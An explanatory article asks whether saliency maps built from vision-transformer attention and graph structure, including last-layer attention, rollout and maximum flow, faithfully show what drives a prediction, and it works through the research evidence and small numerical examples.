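# Do saliency maps read from attention and graph structure show what drives a vision model's prediction?

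## Saliency maps, vision transformers and what faithfulness means

A saliency map gives each pixel, patch or graph edge of an image a score meant to show how much that part matters to a classifier's prediction. People usually view it as a heat map over the image, with warm colours for high scores. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in a model, and in medical imaging the maps are a common way to explain a prediction to a clinician.

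*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presents an early version of the saliency map, which ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of one class. A pixel's saliency is the size of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel, or how fast the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Computing this derivative requires no assumptions about what the parts of the network do. Many later maps instead use internal weights, taken from the attention of a vision transformer or from the edges of a network that treats the image as a graph. These maps are appealing because the model already computes the weights when it runs, and the weights look like a record of where information went. Following a single image through the network helps us judge whether they are.

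### One image through a vision transformer

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer, a design from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. Their base model, still a standard object of study, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. A patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a token, the vector that stands for the patch inside the network. The model adds a learned vector to each token to encode the patch's position. It then puts a class token in front, which starts out the same for every image, so 197 tokens enter the first of twelve layers.

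Each layer has two steps, attention and a feed-forward network. In the attention step, learned matrices compute three vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token *i*'s query with token *j*'s key measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns the matches for token *i* into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses these weights to average the values of all the tokens. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a query, this is

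$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output} = AV.$$

$A$ is the attention matrix. Row *i* contains the weights that token *i* uses to average the values of all tokens, including its own. Each layer of the base model has twelve units called heads, which perform this computation in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. Another learned matrix combines their results. With twelve layers, the model produces 144 attention matrices of 197 by 197 weights for each image.

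The layer adds the output of attention to the existing token through a skip connection. The feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and a second skip connection adds its result in the same way. Attention is therefore the only step that moves content from one patch to another, which is a large part of why people read explanations from it.

After the twelfth layer, a final linear layer takes only the class token as input and produces one number per class, the logit or class score. A softmax converts these logits into probabilities. The difference matters for saliency because the probability of "dog" can rise when the logit for "cat" falls, with no new evidence for a dog. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the unnormalised class score.

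The same computation can be drawn as a graph, with a node for every token at every layer and an edge from token *j* in one layer to token *i* in the next, weighted by attention. A path from a patch to the final class token is a route by which the patch's content could have reached the prediction. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) used this graph for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. They also pointed out that tokens mix from layer to layer, so a token in a late layer no longer represents only the input it began as. Vision graph networks, another type of image model, link patches in an explicit graph and pass messages along the links.

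### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers kept conflating plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. A saliency map is faithful to the degree that its scores match the actual influence of the scored parts on the model's output. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, set a strict ideal in which the map picks out every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

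A saliency map can look right without showing what drove the model's prediction. If a model correctly labels a photograph of a table tennis match "ping-pong ball", a map that highlights the ball is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on the players instead. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tested such pictures by removing one patch token at a time and recording the fall in the model's confidence. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, the most influential patch outside the box around the ball had, on average, 3.35 times the influence of the most influential patch inside it. Some of that difference is expected, because the ball may fill a single patch, and a maximum over nearly two hundred other patches is more likely to be large. Still, when Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred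 high-scoring images, they found that models often relied on context when the object was tiny, and on the people in sports pictures.

Real maps can hide such a difference. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) compared how much accuracy models lost when noise was added to either the object or the background. The models differed widely in how sensitive they were to the background. Yet saliency maps from Grad-CAM, a popular gradient-based method, overlapped with the object to about the same degree on average in every model, so a person comparing the maps would have missed most of the differences found by adding noise.

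A faithful map can also look wrong to an expert. If a model diagnoses a tumour from an irrelevant feature of the scan, a faithful map will highlight that feature. A clinician will find the map useless or absurd, but for an engineer it may be the most valuable one in the set.

Researchers still infer how a model behaves from how its maps look. *Inhibited Self-Attention*, a 2026 paper that proposes a modified attention step, infers that standard vision transformers often rely on background shortcuts, because their attention maps show correct classifications with little attention on the object. This may well be true, but the inference requires the maps to be faithful. Kang and colleagues tested a similar inference by computing how far influence lay outside the object in each image, once from attention maps and once from removing tokens. Over images that every model classified correctly, the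 correlation between the two measures for the model trained on labels was 0.31 for peak values and 0.23 for averages. For DINO, which has the same architecture but learned without labels, it was 0.61 and 0.81. The same inference from attention maps can therefore be fairly safe for one model and poor for another.

People's preferences among maps cannot show whether a map is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a map's usefulness to people cannot either. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its answers.

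Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so there is always some input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Four claims about a score

Saliency methods differ in what their scores are supposed to mean, and we need to know that meaning before we can ask how faithful a map is. As a toy example, suppose a logit is zero for a blank image and three patches independently add 4, 2 and 1 to it.

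The weakest useful claim about a saliency map is that parts with higher scores have more influence on the prediction. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 satisfy this claim if the first part has the most influence and the third has the least. Simonyan and colleagues set out to provide this kind of ranking, which is enough for someone who only wants to know where to look first.

A stronger claim is that the sizes of the scores are right. The scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 fail here because they put the second patch almost level with the first, when it has half the influence. Scores of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 pass. According to Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, the core assumption behind such maps is that higher-scoring pixels should matter more and that a larger gap in score should go with a larger gap in influence. Anyone who interprets the shades of a heat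 map, and not just their order, relies on the size claim.

One can also claim that the scores add up to the output. In the toy model, only 4, 2 and 1 will do among the sets so far. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this completeness. Writing $F(x)$ for the output on the image, $F(x')$ for the output on a neutral baseline such as a black image, and $a_i$ for the scores, it requires

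$$\sum_i a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

A stricter related property, conservation, requires the total to hold at every layer as a method passes scores back through the network. Requiring a fixed total gives the scores a unit, so a score of 2 means two points of logit and a negative score means evidence against the class. But a correct total doesn't guarantee a correct ranking, since scores of 1, 2 and 4 also add up to 7 and put the patches in exactly the wrong order.

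When inputs interact, methods whose scores add up to the change in output can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the lesser of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Their method, integrated gradients, sums the derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the input. It gives all the credit to $x_1$, the input that limits the result. A method from the economics of cost sharing, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could arrive, gives each a half. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of them is "somewhat subjective". Setting either input to zero on its own lowers the output by 1, so measuring influence that way gives each input a score of 1, for a total of 2, although the output is only 1 above its baseline value.

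The last claim is that the scores follow the path the computation took inside the network. This is the natural claim for a map made from attention weights or graph edges, whereas the other three claims concern only inputs and outputs. For example, a network that returns $x_1$ and one that computes $x_1 + x_2 - x_2$ give the same output for every input, but an accurate account of the second network's path has to include $x_2$, even though it cancels out.

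Sundararajan and colleagues rule this out with an axiom called implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that always give the same outputs receive the same scores, however they work inside. Jacovi and Goldberg found much the same premise behind many tests of faithfulness. A map that tracks the route through the network will sometimes break the axiom, and whether to prefer the map or the axiom depends on the purpose. Someone repairing the second network would want to know about the cancelled branch, but someone asking whether the prediction depends on the background would not. Faithfulness here means influence on the output, so tracking the route counts in a map's favour only as far as the route predicts that influence.

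### Why there is no answer key

Checking a saliency map would be simple if each image came with a correct map to compare it with. Image collections come with labels, and often with boxes that people have drawn around the objects, but a box shows where an object is, not what the network used. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may also have contributed to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human labels as a standard because they bring in people's ideas of what the model should do, and an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well. An expert can't produce the correct map by inspecting the network either. The base vision transformer has 86 million learned parameters, and anyone who understood them well enough to judge the saliency map would not need it.

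An alternative is to remove parts of the image and measure how the output changes. These tests measure influence, but the result depends on which parts are removed together and what replaces them. An image with 196 patches has about 10<sup>59</sup> possible subsets of patches, so any test covers only a tiny fraction of them. An image with missing pieces may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the score can fall because the image is unusual, regardless of what the missing pieces contained. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no experimental test that separated the effects of the artificial change to the image, a faulty model and a faulty map. For example, if a map for "cow" highlights the grass, the model may depend on grass or the map may be wrong, and the map alone is not enough to tell which.

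A deeper problem is that a pixel's importance can be ambiguous even in a model simple enough to write out in full. Simonyan and colleagues began from a linear model, a weighted sum of pixels, in which they took the weights to give each pixel's importance. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, with an example that can be adapted to images. A shadow darkens the patch containing the object by an amount *s*, so the patch's brightness is the useful signal minus *s*. A patch of bare wall records only *s*. The best model adds the two patches, which cancels the shadow. Whether this model uses the wall depends on how the wall patch is changed. If the wall patch alone is repainted, the output changes by the same amount as the patch. If the shadow in the real scene deepens, both patches change but the output does not.

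Each answer is correct for its own intervention. If faithfulness means influence on the model's output, the repainting is the relevant test, and a high score for the wall is faithful. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from that score that walls help to predict the class. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a failing of the methods, since people use them to draw such conclusions. They trace it to a habit of defining importance as whatever the algorithm computes, which leaves no independent standard for judging the algorithm wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly warns that most methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these equal causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

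Researchers can establish part of what a faithful saliency map should show by planting a cue in the training images. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted cues such as a hospital's tag on the X-rays of one age group. They confirmed that adding the cue to other images changed the models' predictions, so a faithful map had to show the cue. For models not trained this way, researchers use proxies for faithfulness. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to the next, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes for language models.

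## What a single attention map leaves out

The usual attention map of an image uses only the last layer. To make it, people average the class token's row of the attention matrix over that layer's heads, drop the class token's weight on itself and arrange the other 196 weights in the patch grid. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, but for models without a class token they average the attention each token receives from all the others.

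The map uses only 12 of the 28,368 rows of attention weights that the model computes for an image, and it leaves out the vectors that the weights multiply. The 12 rows come from the last layer, which is a sensible choice because they control the last transfer of content from the patches to the class token.

### Weights without values

An attention weight sets how much of a token's value vector enters the average, whatever that vector contains. Suppose the class token puts a weight of 0.9 on patch *a* and 0.1 on patch *b*. At full weight, the value of patch *a* would add 0.1 to the score for "dog", and the value of patch *b* would add 5. Their contributions are

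$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5.$$

The map shows *a* as nine times as important as *b*, although *b* contributes more than five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, made this objection for language models. They wrote the output of a head for token *i* as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j),$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is token *j*'s vector after the value matrix and the head's part of the output matrix have transformed it. They proposed measuring the length, or norm, of the whole product $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone.

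They then compared the two measures in BERT, a language transformer that also has twelve layers of twelve heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the length of $f(x)$ was on average 22% of its mean. Variation of that size would make a map less accurate without reversing it as in the example. The problem was much worse for some tokens, including the separator, a marker between passages that carries no content of its own. BERT puts very large weights on separators, but their transformed vectors are short. Weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary words, so the weights were systematically misleading for separators but erred in no consistent direction for ordinary words. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this explains why Clark and colleagues (2019) found that changing the weights on separators did not affect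 BERT's predictions.

A vector's length is still an incomplete measure because it ignores direction. If patch *b*'s value lowered the "dog" score by 5 instead of raising it, both its weight and its length could stay the same. Attention weights are never negative, so the map cannot show evidence against a class. *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling*, by Englebert, Stassin and colleagues, argues that raw attention is not a valid explanation of a vision transformer, partly because it omits the value vectors.

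### The rest of the network

The class token enters the last layer with information from the previous eleven layers. The skip connection carries all of it past the attention step, so the last layer's attention map doesn't show it. If the incoming class token already accounts for 6 points of the "dog" score, the 0.59 points that attention adds in the example are a minor addition, and the map describes only that addition. The feed-forward network then transforms the result nonlinearly, which can enlarge, cancel or reverse a patch's contribution. The figures of 0.09 and 0.5 are correct only if everything after the attention step is linear.

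Another problem, which Abnar and Zuidema pointed out, is that earlier layers mix information between tokens. The map assigns a token's whole weight to the patch where the token started, but by the last layer a token that started on grass may hold mostly content from the dog beside it. The map would then highlight the grass, even if repainting the grass hardly changed the score. Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to try to trace such content back to its origin.

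Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. If one of twelve heads gives a patch a weight of 0.9 and the others give it none, the average is 0.075, and the patch looks slightly less important than one that gets 0.08 from every head. But each head has its own values and its own part of the output matrix, so the head with the 0.9 weight may determine the predicted class while the others contribute little.

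Finally, the map is class-agnostic because the model computes all its attention weights before the final linear layer computes any class scores. A photograph of a dog and a cat therefore has the same map for "dog" as for "cat". But the patches' contributions depend on the class. For "cat", the values of patches *a* and *b* might add 4 and −1 to the score at full weight, while the attention weights would still be 0.9 and 0.1.

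### Is attention an explanation?

These omissions show that an attention map can be wrong, but not how often. Language researchers began arguing about that with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which set two requirements for attention weights. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Jain and Wallace mainly tested recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and keep a running state. One attention layer then averages the states to produce the answer.

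Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. In recurrent networks, the mean rank correlation on film reviews was 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. On posts about baseball and hockey, both were around 0.1. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention step, the correlation between attention and gradients was much higher, at about 0.65 for both datasets. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were lower in the recurrent networks because the state at one word can contain information from all the others, which is the same mixing problem that vision transformers have.

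*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) objects that Jain and Wallace's correlation measure is often misleading, since the order of the many unimportant words adds a lot of noise. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged this possibility, but argued that noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and the effects of leaving words out. Those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention.

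To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace kept the network's states fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the words. The output often barely moved, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on the word "waste", but they found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same prediction. One exception was a model that diagnosed diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its weights changed the positive predictions a great deal, probably because a few words in the notes were strong evidence.

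Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search had too few constraints. A trained network computes its attention weights from the text, using parameters it learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead chosen new weights for each text separately, without using those parameters. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens. With that many adjustable weights and a single output number, it is unsurprising that many combinations give the same answer.

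Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every word the same weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01. They concluded that these datasets could not settle the question and dropped them. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. This was harder than changing the weights text by text, but on film reviews one such model kept its F1 score at 0.906 with substantially different weights. To compare the alternative weights with the originals, they gave both kinds to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with weights from a model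 trained to use different attention. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter that was useful even outside the model that produced them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing, and they confirmed with their own trained models that alternative weights exist. But they rejected the inference that the original weights are meaningless, and described attention as *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation. If faithfulness means influence on the output, the correlations are more important evidence than the alternative weights. Shuffling the weights changes a step inside the network, while a saliency map is meant to show how the output would change if the input changed.

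### Different weights, same output

Jain and Wallace found their alternative weights by searching, but for long inputs simple algebra guarantees that alternatives exist. Brunner and colleagues made this point in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020), and it applies to the base vision transformer. Each head there has value vectors of length 64. The head's output for the class token is $aV$, where $a$ is the row of 197 weights and $V$ is the 197 by 64 matrix of values. A change $\delta$ to the weights leaves this output exactly as it was if

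$$\delta V = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0.$$

These are 65 equations in 197 unknowns, so the weights can move in at least 132 independent directions without changing the head's output or anything computed from it. Softmax weights are all positive, so small steps in these directions still give valid weights. The weights are therefore non-identifiable, meaning that even someone who knew the values and the head's output exactly could not work out the weights.

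Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here too. If the keys stay fixed, the head can change this row only through the class token's query, which has 64 numbers, and almost none of the alternative rows could come from any query. The algebra shows that the output does not determine the map, but the map the model computed could still be a good guide to influence.

Non-identifiability carries over to images because it depends only on the number of tokens and the dimension of the value vectors. The correlations from 2019 apply less directly, since those networks had one attention layer and no skip connection around it, whereas a vision transformer has twelve layers of twelve heads. The closest counterpart for images is Kang and colleagues' comparison of attention with token removal, in which the two agreed fairly well for DINO and poorly for a model trained on labels. In both fields, the agreement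 depends heavily on the model.

### Bright spots in the background

Some vision transformers, like BERT with its separators, give a large share of their attention to tokens with little relevant content. People call these tokens attention sinks. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that DINO's attention maps look clean, while maps from its successor DINOv2 have isolated bright spots, often on plain background. They found similar spots in DeiT-III, which is trained on labels, and in OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with captions.

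In DINOv2, the bright spots coincided with tokens whose vectors were about ten times as long as the rest. In the largest model, 2.37% of tokens had a vector length above 150, while most were below 100. These long tokens first appeared around layer 15 of 40, on image patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues tested what the tokens contained by training linear models on single tokens. The linear models identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they were far better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a single high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy and a normal one 17.1%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the vision model reuses tokens from uninformative patches to store information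 about the whole image.

If they are right, a bright spot over empty sky can accurately show where the class token collected its content but poorly indicate which pixels mattered. Such spots also have such large weights that all the other patches look too dim to tell apart.

To fix this, they trained models with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the maps became smooth. Accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2 and stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III.

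Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got a similar result without retraining. In an OpenCLIP model, they traced the high-norm tokens to a handful of neurons in the feed-forward networks. When they copied these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set their activations to zero everywhere else, the high norm moved to that patch, and so did the class token's attention. They could also arrange the bright spots in the shape of a heart.

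Moving the high norms into an extra token outside the image removed the spots from the map and left the model's accuracy on ImageNet at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere, with no token left to hold the high norms, cut accuracy by about 20%. The model evidently depends on these tokens, but their position in the image, which is all that a map can show, is close to arbitrary.

Another of their experiments shows that a patch can receive high attention even when its content has little influence on the prediction. Misleading words written on objects fooled CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, 50.5% of the time. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the rate fell to 7.5%, almost the same as when they covered the writing with a flat colour. In the models where they measured attention, a patch that receives the high norm also receives much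 of the class token's attention, so the intervention that makes a patch bright on the map also removes most of the influence of its content.

These experiments edit neurons, which changes the attention weights. Jiang and colleagues also mention Nakamura and colleagues (2024), who suppressed the spots by altering the last layer's attention directly and found that the model's features then grouped similar images better.

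Darcet and colleagues' results on OpenCLIP suggest that value vectors also matter here. Even without registers, the high-norm tokens stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values, so the value matrix seemed to filter them out. This was observed in example images and not measured, but it resembles the worked example, where a large weight falls on a value that adds little. Such a sink could still be useful to the model. The weights in a row must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute can do little harm by putting its weight on a token with an unimportant value. Kobayashi and colleagues support the same interpretation of BERT's separators.

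Baxevanakis and colleagues, who repeated Darcet and colleagues' experiments on more models, found that the misleading spots in an attention map cannot, in general, be found by looking for long (high-norm) vectors and then deleted. In the large version of DINOv2, some patches had very high attention but normal norms. High-norm tokens also appeared in small models, namely the small DeiT-III and the base OpenCLIP. These tokens did not always store information about the whole image. In one model from the PVT family, which reduces the image's resolution in stages, a high-norm token gave 63.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.3% for a normal token.

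Sinks also cause problems for engineers who speed up a model by discarding or merging tokens. *ASAP* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) merged tokens whose attention patterns resembled the sink's, assuming they were background. DeiT-Base, a standard model, lost 0.12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet when the patterns came from multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers, and 2.37 points when they came from a single layer's matrix. The single layer was evidently worse at identifying which tokens the model could do without. This is only indirect evidence about the usual map, though, because the single layer was an early one and the method compares whole rows of weights.

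### Filtering the weights

Some researchers think that attention is worth keeping if one cleans it up. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that averaging over heads buries strong signals under flat, uninformative ones. Their method first combines the attention matrices of all layers as rollout does, but separately for each head. For each head it then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the combined weights and applies a threshold:

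$$\bar{A}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{A}_{ij} \ge \mu + K\sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the head's combined matrix and $K$ sets how unusual a weight must be to survive. The final map adds up the heads' filtered matrices, counting each head in proportion to its largest weight, and uses the class token's row. A class-specific version multiplies the attention weights by gradients first.

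Ayyar and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing how the prediction changed when they removed the highest-scoring parts of the image first and when they removed the lowest-scoring parts first. A larger difference indicates a more faithful map. On 5,000 ImageNet images, filtered attention scored 8.05 and its class-specific version 8.33. Random maps scored 0.02, and a map that highlights the centre of every image scored 1.26. The best method, AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores back through the whole network, scored 8.69. By this test, filtered attention contains a lot of information about what the model uses.

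Much of that information was there before the filtering. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the filter raised rollout's insertion score from 0.848 to 0.867, while the spread across images was about 0.09. On a set of more crowded scenes, the score went from 0.517 to 0.518. The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence returns as the test restores the highest-scoring parts of the image. The filter had a clearer effect on plausibility. The correlation with maps of where people looked rose from 0.41 to 0.45 on the buildings and from 0.55 to 0.60 on the crowded scenes. Ayyar and colleagues count agreement with human gaze as a merit in its own right, but it is not evidence of faithfulness.

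The threshold also treats rare, large weights as informative, but the weights on attention sinks are rare and large without being informative. In a model with bright spots in the background, the filter could keep the spots and delete the fainter weights on the object. It still leaves out the value vectors, and because it sets all surviving weights in a head to one, the sizes of the final scores are little help in judging relative influence. The result is a rough ranking that is quick to compute. On the base vision transformer, Ayyar and colleagues' filtered map took 0.012 seconds per image and AttnLRP took 0.09.

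## Attention as a graph: rollout, maximum flow and random walks

Tokens mix as they pass through a vision transformer, so the last layer's attention map can credit the wrong patch. One remedy is to treat attention as a graph and follow its edges back through every layer to the input patches. Rollout treats an edge's weight as the share of content that passes along it, maximum flow treats it as the most that could pass, and random walks treat it as the chance that a walker takes that edge. These interpretations can give very different maps for the same model.

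### Attention rollout

In attention rollout, Abnar and Zuidema treat each attention weight as a share. If token *i* gives token *j* a weight of 0.4, they count 40% of what token *i* takes in through attention as coming from token *j*. A path's contribution is the product of the shares along it, and a patch's score is the sum of the contributions of all paths from the patch to the final class token. The base vision transformer has about 10<sup>25</sup> such paths for each patch, but multiplying the attention matrices adds up their contributions.

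The skip connections need edges too. If we ignore the value vectors and write $X$ for the stacked tokens, the attention step computes $X + AX = (I + A)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The rows of $I + A$ sum to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them to turn them back into shares. With $A_l$ the attention matrix of layer *l*, averaged over heads, and $L$ the number of layers, rollout is

$$\tilde{A}_l = 0.5A_l + 0.5I, \qquad R = \tilde{A}_L \tilde{A}_{L-1} \cdots \tilde{A}_1.$$

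The saliency map is the class token's row of $R$, without the class token's score for itself.

Take a model with two layers and three tokens, in the order class, *a*, *b*. In layer 1 the attention matrix is

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and in layer 2 the class token's row is (0, 0.9, 0.1). The last layer's map therefore scores *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.1. But token *a* took 80% of its attention in layer 1 from *b*, so much of what the class token reads from *a* may have started in *b*.

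Mixing in the identity turns the class row of layer 2 into (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) and the rows of layer 1 into (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). Rollout adds up three routes to each patch, through the class token, *a* and *b* in the middle of the network:

$$a: \; 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.37$$

$$b: \; 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.45 \times 0.4 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.33$$

The remaining 0.30 goes to the class token's own starting vector, which is the same for every image. Patch *a* still leads, but its nine-to-one lead has almost disappeared.

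That result depends heavily on giving the skip connection a share of one half. With the same attention weights, rollout gives *a* 0.18 and *b* 0.82 if the skip share is zero, but 0.22 and 0.11 if it is 0.8, which reverses the order of the patches. A share of one half assumes that the skip connection and the attention step always contribute equally. Nothing in the architecture makes them do so, and the true proportion can differ for every token in every layer.

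Rollout also leaves out most of what a single attention map leaves out. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, averages over the heads, and gives the same map for every class. Abnar and Zuidema advised caution in interpreting the scores because they rest on many simplifying assumptions.

### Attention flow

Attention flow, the other method from the same paper, treats the attention weights as pipe capacities. A patch's score is the maximum flow between the final class token and that patch, computed as if the network carried flow for no other patch. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its capacity is the smallest weight along it, whereas rollout multiplies the weights. Paths that share a pipe also share its capacity, so the maximum flow is generally not the sum of the paths' separate capacities.

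In the example, the paths to any one patch happen not to share pipes, so their flows can be added. For *a*, the path through the class token carries 0.2 and the path through *a* itself carries 0.45, for a total of 0.65. For *b*, the paths carry 0.2, 0.4 and 0.05, which also total 0.65.

| Rule | Score for *a* | Score for *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Rollout, no skip share | 0.18 | 0.82 |
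| Rollout, skip share 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Rollout, skip share 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Maximum flow, skip share 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Every row uses the same model and differs only in the rule for reading the graph. The tie under maximum flow is typical of the method. Abnar and Zuidema observed that maximum flow spreads the scores over a set of heavily attended tokens without distinguishing sharply between them, while rollout gives more focused maps.

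Treating attention weights as capacities is odd, since the network uses them as proportions. Abnar and Zuidema defended the choice by its results. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, then blanked out each word in turn and recorded the effect on the prediction. Across 2,000 sentences, the mean rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for the last layer's attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The corresponding correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

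These are large improvements over the last layer, but the class token's attention in the first layer had a correlation of 0.69 with the blanking effects, so tracing content through all six layers was hardly better than using the first layer alone. On a larger model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema tested no image models.

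Flow also takes much more computation than rollout. For *n* tokens and *d* layers, they say rollout's running time is proportional to $dn^2$ and flow's to its square, $d^2n^4$. For the base vision transformer, these expressions equal about 466,000 and 217 billion. Faster maximum-flow algorithms now exist, but their running time still grows quickly with the number of tokens.

### Is the flow a fair division of credit?

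In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argued that attention flow has a stronger justification than rollout. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. It gives each player the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible joining order. It is the only rule that divides the whole payoff, gives equal shares to interchangeable players, gives nothing to players who never add anything, and, when two games are combined, gives each player the sum of their shares in the two games.

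Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim holds for one particular game, in which the players are tokens from a single layer, such as the input tokens, and the payoff of a group is the flow that passes through its members. They compute one maximum flow for the whole graph and score each token by the flow that leaves it. They reason that tokens in the same layer aren't connected to each other, so blocking one token reduces the total by exactly that token's flow and doesn't change the flow through the others. A token therefore adds the same amount to the payoff whatever order the tokens join in, and that amount is its Shapley value.

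Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, pointed out that tokens in the same layer can still compete for capacity elsewhere in the graph. In the example, the maximum flow is 0.65 if it may end only at *a* or only at *b*, but 0.90 if it may end at either. Patch *a* therefore adds 0.65 when it joins first but only 0.25 when it joins after *b*.

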